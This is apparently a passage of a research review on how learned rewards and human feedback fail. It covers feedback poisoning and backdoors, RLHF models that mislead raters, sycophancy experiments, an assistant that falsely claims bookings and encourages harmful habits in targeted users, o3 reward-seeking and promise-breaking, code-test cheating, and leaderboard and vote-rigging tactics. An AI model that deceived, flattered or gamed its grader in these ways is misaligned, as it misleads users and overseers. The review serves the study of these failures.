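Filters that look for strange text can miss poisoned examples, which need not look strange. Wu, Hong and colleagues tested two such filters on their supervised fine-tuning data, and the filters caught almost none of the poisoned examples. These examples were more predictable than the clean ones, so a filter for unusually predictable text might have done better, at least until attackers adapted to it.

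Preference labels cannot be checked against a correct answer, because none exists. A developer who discards every unusual choice will also discard the sincere choices of people with minority tastes. Filtering out harmful content does not work either, because safety training needs examples of harmful requests and replies.

Changing how raters work may be more promising. Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompt and another compare the replies. A malicious rater could still insert a cue into a prompt but usually would not control the label that teaches the model how to respond to it. Developers could also ask three randomly chosen raters to judge each comparison and keep the majority's choice. If 5% of raters were malicious, they would have a majority on only about 0.7% of comparisons. Using three raters would triple the cost of labelling and would not help when the attacker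 supplies the whole dataset.

### How realistic the attacks are

Corrupting 5% of the feedback is hard for an attacker inside a large workforce of raters, because one rater in twenty would have to take part if everyone did the same amount of work. It is much easier for someone who publishes a dataset, because that person can choose how much of it to corrupt. Wu, Hong and colleagues built poisoned datasets that also raised models' scores on well-known benchmarks, which would give developers a reason to use them, but they did not test whether any developer would do so.

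The experiments were also simpler than training at a large company. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, often far fewer, and researchers usually trained them in one or two stages on a single public dataset. A company may combine many data sources, check its raters and train in several rounds. These steps could weaken an attack, though each additional source also gives attackers another opportunity to insert corrupted feedback.

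All of these studies simulated their attackers, and none documents a case in which someone poisoned the feedback of a deployed assistant. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because a successful backdoor leaves ordinary behaviour almost unchanged and only the attacker knows the cue.

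## Experiments with human raters and users

People who poison data give false feedback on purpose, but honest raters also reward bad replies when they cannot tell which ones are true or good for them. Simulated raters that score replies with the true reward never make this mistake, so researchers have to study it with real people. In their experiments, people gave higher ratings to confident and flattering replies, and RLHF made some models' mistakes harder to spot.

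### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to rate the quality of 900 texts from 1 to 5, and another to mark ten kinds of error in the same texts. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusing to answer lowered it the most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect.

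Raters may care about factual errors but fail to notice them. To test this, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write assertively or cautiously, then themselves checked a sample of 300 texts for each kind of error. The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers, and the difference was larger for assertive texts and smaller for cautious ones. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

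Assertiveness correlated with the quality score (0.68), but this does not prove that assertive wording raises the score, because good texts may also sound more assertive. The evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive is preliminary. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality, but it also differed from them in other ways. The researchers' own checks were not independent either, since the researchers knew what the experiment was testing.

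### Raters after RLHF

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF widens the gap between what is correct and what looks correct. They used two tasks with known answers and compared people's judgements of the same model before and after RLHF.

In the first task, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to read the passage and the argument and decide which answer was right. In the second task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs to solve difficult problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program to decide whether it worked, and they could write and run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct judgements and did not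 know which version of the model they were judging.

The researchers trained the question-answering model with two rewards, one learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so the programming reward was 1 for passing the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. This imitated the raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

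| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely increased in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, raters were wrong more than half the time. If correctness had not changed, the table would imply that about a third of the rise in their error rate came from rejecting correct answers. In programming, by the same calculation, almost all of the rise came from accepting programs that did not work.

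The raters did not become careless. Those judging answers used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the task and reward. Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward and evaluated them on 160 of the 250 questions from each task. Correctness then improved, and false acceptances rose much less. This suggests that flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning alone, caused the problem.

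The trained question-answering model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and consistent arguments, whereas the starting model sometimes contradicted itself. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so raters relied more on their own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The starting model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but raters could easily find its mistake because the code was clearly laid out.

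Nobody had asked either model to mislead people. This may matter for detection, because a method that almost perfectly identified bad programs from a deliberately backdoored model did little better than chance on those from the RLHF-trained model.

The experiment covered two tasks and two small models. The programming result comes from ten raters and is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), and the reward in that task was a rule rather than learned from people. Raters with more time would presumably have caught more mistakes, since people without a time limit had established the correct answers to the reading questions. But Wen and colleagues point out that people who vote on public chat platforms may spend even less time, only about a minute on a judgement.

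### Users who prefer flattery

Wen and colleagues' raters had no personal interest in which answer was right, but Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*) that people who ask for advice about their own conduct often do have such an interest.

They first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people. This seems to be an average of percentage-point differences across three sets of prompts:

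- For general requests for advice, the models' rate was 48 points above the human rate of 39%.
- For disputes posted on a Reddit forum, the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. The human rate was 0% by design, because the researchers had selected posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong.
- For statements about harmful actions, such as faking a signature, the models' rate was 47%.

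The first and third figures exclude replies that took no explicit position. For the median model, this left only 885 of the 3,027 replies to general requests. The models are also no longer new. The tests ran between March and August 2025 and included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute in which the Reddit community had judged them to be wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot, GPT-4o, was instructed to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

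People who got the flattering replies were more convinced that they were right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour, by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and 10% in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person in an imagined dispute, 50% of those who had read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

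Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they were 13% more likely to say they would use the flattering chatbot again for similar questions. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its effect on their judgement. Many described the flattering chatbot as fair or objective.

These experiments compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition, so they cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more apologetic. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. All the participants lived in the United States, and the researchers measured participants' intentions immediately afterwards, not their later behaviour. A later review, *Sycophancy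 and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, calls the study pivotal evidence that sycophancy is a psychosocial safety concern, but the experiments were about how people handle disputes and did not measure mental health.

A developer who trained an assistant on such ratings would reward flattery. With a weak KL penalty, a modest majority preference for flattering replies could produce an assistant that almost always flatters, as in the tea and coffee example. Cheng and colleagues think that optimising for immediate satisfaction has probably already made assistants more flattering, but they did not train any models to test this.

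Having outsiders judge the replies might help, since they have less reason to want the user to be right. This would fit the difference Bhattacharjee and colleagues found between paid crowdworkers and Chatbot Arena voters.

### Simulated users who reward harmful replies

Repeatedly training an assistant on real users' approval and watching for harm would be expensive and ethically difficult. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) therefore used language models to play the users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which needs only a thumbs up or thumbs down for each conversation. After each round, the simulated users gave feedback on new conversations with the updated model.

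Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the assistant learned to claim that it had booked the ticket, or to persuade the user not to take the trip. It agreed with extreme political opinions. When users were unsure about doing something harmful, such as trying a drug, it left out the drawbacks, because the simulated users tended to enjoy the experience and then rate the assistant higher. Williams and colleagues concede that this last setting was unrealistic.

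One experiment used a setting that resembled therapy and made only some of the users susceptible. These users approved when the assistant encouraged a harmful habit, while the others approved of sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the assistant learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged their harmful habits, while still advising everyone else properly.

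Training favours this because it can win the most approval. If each user approves of only one kind of reply, giving everyone sound advice wins 98% approval, and encouraging everyone's habits wins 2%. An assistant that tells the two groups apart can win 100%. The average gain over sound advice for everyone is only two percentage points, but in conversations with susceptible users, only harmful replies win approval.

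The resulting behaviour resembles a backdoor, although no attacker planted it. Training did not change scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, presumably because the tests did not contain the relevant cues. Adding safety data to the training mix had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the mix. Filtering out harmful conversations with a second language model worked better. In the booking task, it stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant more often steered users away from making one, which is harder to detect.

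The experiment shows what training can do if some users reward harmful replies, but it doesn't show how many real users would reward them. The researchers decided what the simulated users approved of and wrote the cues that distinguished them. Many descriptions of the susceptible users implied that they were gullible, though the result held without this hint. Paid raters would be harder to target individually, because an assistant usually has no information about who will judge its reply.

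### Feedback after the consequences

A rater who judges advice before acting on it has to predict the outcome, and the advice itself can distort that prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting feedback after the rater has seen the consequences. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so the method simulates them.

The main test was a simulated shop. A chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. If the customer bought nothing, the true reward was 0. If they bought a product without the feature they needed, it was −1. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid, so paying \$1,000 when \$800 would have been enough gave a reward of 0.8.

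Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three has it. An honest chatbot says so, and the customer buys nothing and gets 0. A chatbot that falsely promises 8K may get a better rating at the end of the conversation, but the customer buys the wrong television and gets −1. If the customer discovers the resolution before rating the chatbot, lying no longer earns it a better rating.

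A 70-billion-parameter language model played the customers, simulated the outcomes and supplied the feedback. When it rated conversations immediately, RLHF raised satisfaction but drove the true reward below zero. This is a worse result than that of Wen and colleagues, who saw approval rise while correctness barely changed, though the customers here were simulated. When the simulated customers learned the outcome before giving feedback, satisfaction and true reward rose together. Although all the training was about shopping, immediate feedback also made the chatbot less accurate on TruthfulQA, a test of general truthfulness, while feedback after the outcome made it more accurate. Simulated restaurant recommendations and course advice gave similar results for the true reward.

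The simulated outcome depends on what the customer does, not on what the chatbot promised. Liang and colleagues argue that this protects the method even if the simulation has errors, because the chatbot cannot improve the outcome by describing it more favourably. They also report an online study in which real participants got better outcomes from the chatbots trained on hindsight feedback and were more satisfied with them.

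Shopping advice is relatively easy to evaluate, because the customer soon finds out whether the television has 8K resolution, and a simulation can look this up. The consequences of personal advice take longer to appear and are harder to judge. Someone who took flattering advice and never apologised may not learn what an apology would have achieved, and could still rate the advice highly a year later.

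## What deployed systems have shown

OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two cases in which a faulty reward changed ChatGPT's behavior. The cases show that such faults can reach products that hundreds of millions of people use. The evidence about causes is weaker, because it comes from the developer and neither case had a control group.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest explanation.

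OpenAI trains such updates with reinforcement learning on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down. It thinks users' ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because they sometimes favour agreeable replies, as the ratings in Cheng and colleagues' experiments did.

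Adding a new signal can reverse which reply training favours, even if the old signals stay the same. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 2 points above a flattering one, and users' ratings score the flattering one 3 points higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the ratings have 20%, the candid reply leads by 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1 point. If each has 50%, the flattering reply leads by half a point. OpenAI does not give the real weights, or say whether the primary signal was itself learned from people's preferences.

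Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who were given the new model seemed to like it. A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which is much the same information as the new reward signal. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would therefore do well on them.

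Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though some of them were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

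Restoring the previous version of GPT‑4o brought back more balanced replies, which is good evidence that something in the update caused the sycophancy. It does not show which change was responsible, because OpenAI withdrew them all together. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. To measure the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, OpenAI would have to train the same model without it, and it reports no such comparison. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. A few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had given a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

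### The goblins

OpenAI traced a less harmful fault in greater detail. According to its *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and its use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI then found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen the optional "Nerdy" personality. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy replies as in others.

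The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which explains some of the difference. To see whether training had contributed, OpenAI compared replies to the same task with and without the creature words. Its reward for encouraging the Nerdy personality tended to score replies with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. This figure measures how widespread the bias was, but not how much it raised the scores.

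OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. The habit could then reinforce itself, because OpenAI used its models' replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins many times, and OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the habit. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

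A KL penalty would give little protection against a habit that spreads this way. If fine-tuning has already taught the starting policy to mention goblins, the penalty helps preserve that habit.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids mentioning goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

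The evidence for the cause is stronger here than for GPT-4o, because OpenAI could compare the reward's scores for replies to the same task. The evidence that the habit spread from the Nerdy training is less direct. Something else in training could have made creature words more common both with and without the Nerdy instructions, and OpenAI does not report training a model without the Nerdy reward for comparison. OpenAI also does not say whether it learned that reward from people's preferences, so the case shows the effect of a flawed reward, but the flaw may not have come from preference learning.

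### Tuning a model for voters

Outsiders can check more of the evidence about Chatbot Arena, a public website later renamed LMArena and then Arena. A visitor enters a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operators fit Bradley–Terry scores to the votes and rank the models by score. On the site's scale, a 100-point lead corresponds to a 64% win rate. The scores are a learned reward for whole models. A high rank is good publicity, so developers have a reason to optimise for the scores, even though the scores do not themselves train any model.

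When Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025, its announcement, quoted by Willison, said that an "experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1417 on the LMArena leaderboard. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that this version ranked second, but users noticed that the downloadable version lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style. LMArena then published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version. The Decoder (2025) found that its replies in them were consistently longer and more heavily formatted. According to AiNews, the public version did worse than several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when LMArena tested it.

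In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", The Decoder reports.

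The two versions of Maverick are closer to a controlled comparison than either of OpenAI's cases, because similar voters judged both and the main known difference was the tuning. Tuning for voters can evidently raise a model's rank a great deal. But votes were the only measure, so the comparison does not show that the experimental version was less useful.

### Submitting many versions

A developer can also raise its rank without training a model to appeal to voters, by testing many versions privately and publishing only the best. This is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models instead of replies. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million votes and 243 models and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions shortly before the Llama 4 launch.

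Every score contains some luck because it comes from a limited number of votes, and the highest of several scores usually contains more luck than average. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* attributes the difference to ordinary noise because the error margins overlap. That is correct, but a developer can exploit this noise by publishing only the higher score. With margins of about 21 points either way, the best of 27 identical models would score a little over 20 points too high on average.

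The two sides disagree more about the size of the advantage. In one part of their paper, Singh and colleagues report that testing 10 versions gained about 100 points in simulations, and in another that testing 20 gained about 50. LMArena objects that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which submits models to it.

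New votes on a published model correct for luck in its earlier score, but not for voters' biases. If a developer tests versions that differ only in how many emoji they use, and voters slightly prefer emoji, the developer will publish the version with the most emoji and new voters will still prefer it. LMArena considers this kind of selection useful because it helps developers find their best models, but that is true only if the version voters prefer also serves users best.

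Private testing also gives developers more of the voters' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data. When they raised the share of this data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefits on other tasks were limited. LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses a language model as judge, so the result does not show that the model would gain as much with human voters.

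Arena has since changed its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still allows developers to test several private versions of a model. If they release one, its score remains preliminary until it has collected enough new votes. A developer that publishes a score before releasing the model must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical.

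### Rigging the votes

Voters can also cheat if they can tell which model wrote a reply. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that a simple classifier based on word counts could identify a target model's replies with over 95% accuracy when the attacker chose suitable prompts. In simulations on past votes, moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first took about 3,100 false votes. The attacker also had to enter about 206,000 prompts, because the site picks models at random and the target seldom appeared.

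Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, made vote rigging more efficient by using comparisons in which the model being promoted does not appear. For instance, a vote against the model ranked just above it lowers that rival's score, helping the promoted model overtake it. In simulations based on 1.7 million real votes, this method improved models' ranks with only hundreds of false votes.

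Both papers simulated the attacks offline. The site already limited how fast people could vote and tried to detect bots and malicious users. Its operators worked on *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* to add further defences, such as logins. At the time, they knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking.

### Models that act on beliefs about the grader

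Developers and dishonest voters set out to raise a score, but a model might also learn to work out what its grader rewards and act accordingly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They looked for it in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved partway through a training run. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so these versions were not the model OpenAI released.

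Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeker behaves like a well-intentioned model whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents in which the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to write loops in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. They measured reward-seeking as the difference in how often the two copies write list comprehensions. If the documents only reminded the model that list comprehensions exist, both copies would use them more and the difference would stay at zero.

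The difference, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew as o3's training progressed, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. The difference changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

In a more serious test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then could not finish its task without that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

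| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken the promise nearly as often before it was given any documents, so believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task did not make it less honest. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty, however, made it much more honest. The 9% result may not hold when the model thinks nobody is grading it, because that honesty depends on a belief about the grader.

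Højmark and colleagues checked their measure on a model that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. The average difference was 86 percentage points for this model and 33 for the original. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds that a second reward-hacking model, which seemed to have learned the behavior less thoroughly, changed much less.

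The study measures how far a model's behaviour follows its beliefs about the grader, rather than how much it reasons about the grader. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) had earlier studied this reasoning and found that it increased during training. Measuring only the reasoning can miss some behaviour aimed at the grader. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30–32% of their written reasoning but aimed their final action at it in 39–42% of cases.

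The grader in the invented documents automatically checked verifiable results and was not a reward model learned from people's judgements. The findings are therefore evidence about reinforcement learning in general, and they do not show whether training on learned rewards has the same effect.

### Routes in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) counts a recommended route as correct if it exactly matches the one the driver took. For car journeys worldwide, the learned reward raised the share of correct routes to 49.6%, from 42.8% with a reward based on travel time and hand-tuned penalties. This controlled comparison on new trips measures how well the system predicts drivers' choices, not whether its routes leave them better off.

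In Nottingham, Google's map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the routing system learned a large positive reward for that stretch, which cancelled the penalty for private roads. The reward compensated for the map error rather than describing drivers' preferences. If Google corrected the map but kept the old reward, the road could look better than it is.

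The paper acknowledges that the system will learn some rewards that do not reflect what users want, even after the researchers removed poor-quality trips from the data. The way Google collected the trips may add to this problem, because they come from people who were using the app's navigation, and some presumably took a route because Google Maps had suggested it. The method would then treat the app's advice as evidence of what drivers prefer, much as OpenAI's models learned from goblins that earlier models had written. This error would also be harder to notice than goblins in a model's writing, because drivers don't see how long a better route would have taken.

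## Trials of remedies

Engineers can try to prevent these failures by changing the reward model, the way a policy trains on it, or the feedback people give. They can also build systems that never settle on a single reward. Most trials of such changes use a larger reward model or a language model in place of the true reward, so they are better evidence about over-optimisation than about benefits to real people.

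### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points. Developers use it to catch accidental errors about unfamiliar replies, on which the models are likely to disagree. Suppose three models score a good reply 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and a reply with a quirk 5.0, 1.0 and 0.6. The quirky reply has the higher average, 2.2 against 2.0, but a policy that maximises either the lowest of the three scores or the average minus a tenth of the variance will avoid it.

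Coste and colleagues tested both rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a larger reward model as the true reward. The rules almost eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, they prevented it when combined with a small KL penalty.

An ensemble cannot protect against an error that all its members share. If all the reward models overrate long replies, their scores will agree and the variance will be close to zero. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found several kinds of reward hacking that survived for this reason, even in ensembles whose members were pretrained separately.

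A more recent comparison gave mixed results. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) used three smaller reward models to keep the ensemble's total size similar to that of a single model. On summarising Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter language model, the policy trained with the ensemble beat human-written summaries only 6.1% of the time, compared with 21.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Using larger reward models in the ensemble did not help. But on general instructions with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the policy trained with the ensemble won 38.3% of comparisons, compared with 26.9% for the ordinary policy.

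### Reward models that ignore superficial features

Other researchers train the reward model itself to ignore features such as length. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, use mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Their reward model should reveal as much as possible about which reply people prefer and as little as possible about a chosen bias $b$, such as which reply is longer:

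$$\max_\phi\; I(\text{preference};\, x, y, \bar y) - \lambda\, I(\text{preference};\, b),$$

where $y$ and $\bar y$ are the two replies and λ sets the strength of the correction. In practice, a small classifier tries to guess $b$ from the reward model's internal representation, and training changes the representation to make guessing harder.

The method almost eliminated formatting biases. A standard reward model trained on deliberately biased data preferred bold text to the same text without bold 89.0% of the time, and the corrected model did so 51.2% of the time. Length bias was much harder to remove. The correlation between length and score fell only from 0.533 to 0.468, although preferred replies in the training data had been shorter on average than rejected ones. Part of the remaining correlation may be legitimate, since a longer answer can be better. The method also requires developers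 to name each bias in advance.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, train a reward model without naming any particular bias. The model represents each reply as a list of non-negative factors, and the reward is their weighted sum. It treats both the factors and the weights as uncertain and assumes in advance that most are close to zero, so a superficial feature should lose its weight unless the data strongly support it. On test pairs whose worse replies were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.488 to 0.123. This result can't be compared directly with Li and colleagues' because the models, training data and test pairs were different.

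The benefit to assistants trained with the reward model is less clear. On the eight tests taken both before and after reinforcement learning, one assistant's average score rose from 67.5 to 75.0 and another's only from 62.1 to 62.3. Duan and colleagues report larger gains, from 62.8 to 75.0 and from 55.7 to 62.3, because their starting averages include a ninth test that the final averages omit. Most of the first assistant's gain came from one trivia test, on which its score rose by 39 points. In a blind comparison of 50 pairs of replies, two experts preferred the trained assistant 51% of the time and the original 31%.

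### Looking for exploits before training

Developers can also search for a reward model's weaknesses before they train an assistant with it. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train two models against each other. The Hacker writes replies that score highly on a fixed reward model, while the Auditor uses the reward model's internal representation of each reply to estimate the probability that the reply is genuinely good. The Hacker also gets reward for fooling the Auditor, so it has to keep finding new exploits.

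The finished Auditor then helps train the assistant. If the reward model gives a reply the score $R$ and the Auditor gives a probability $A$ that the reply is genuine, the assistant's reward is $R \times A^\gamma$, where $\gamma$ sets how strongly to penalize suspicious replies. In one test, genuine replies and exploits had almost the same average scores, 0.91 and 0.89, but the Auditor's average probabilities were 0.89 and 0.21. With $\gamma = 2$, replies with these values would receive rewards of 0.72 and 0.04. The formula only makes sense for positive scores, because multiplying a negative score by a fraction raises it.

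The next table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column is the share of programming answers that cheated the tests, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs.

| Training | Sycophancy rate | Helpfulness | Length in tokens | Cheating on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% |
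| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% |
| With an ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's replies | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% |
| With the Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% |

The Auditor prevented nearly all of the increase in sycophancy and hardly reduced helpfulness, but cheating on code was still almost five times as common as before reinforcement learning. The method needs access to the reward model's internal representations. The researchers also checked its examples of good replies against known answers, which many kinds of request do not have. Beigi and colleagues add that the method may miss failures that come from the preference data. If raters preferred flattering replies, the Auditor would learn from examples in which flattery counted as the better choice.

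### When correcting one bias creates another

Removing one bias from a reward can make an assistant exploit another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues showed this in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a leading reward model and a length penalty. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens and did four training runs at each of three values of λ.

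| | No penalty | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the replies as intended, but the assistant became more confident and less accurate. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Reinforcement learning without the penalty left accuracy and confidence at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. A likely reason is that hedging makes replies longer, and reward models already tend to penalise it. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who measured only that and length would have considered the penalty a success.

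Testing the corrected reward model more thoroughly on a fixed set of replies might not reveal the problem. Suppose an assistant can give a correct but padded reply worth 0.8 to the user, a plain correct reply worth 1, or a confident wrong reply worth 0. The reward model scores them 2, 1 and 1.5, and a length correction lowers the padded reply's score to 1. Two assistants then train with a KL penalty of strength 0.25. Before training, the first gives the three replies 50%, 49% and 1% of the time, and the second gives them 50%, 20% and 30% of the time.

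| | Wrong replies with original reward | Wrong replies with corrected reward | Average quality with original reward | Average quality with corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assistant | 0.3% | 7% | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Second assistant | 7% | 76% | 0.74 | 0.21 |

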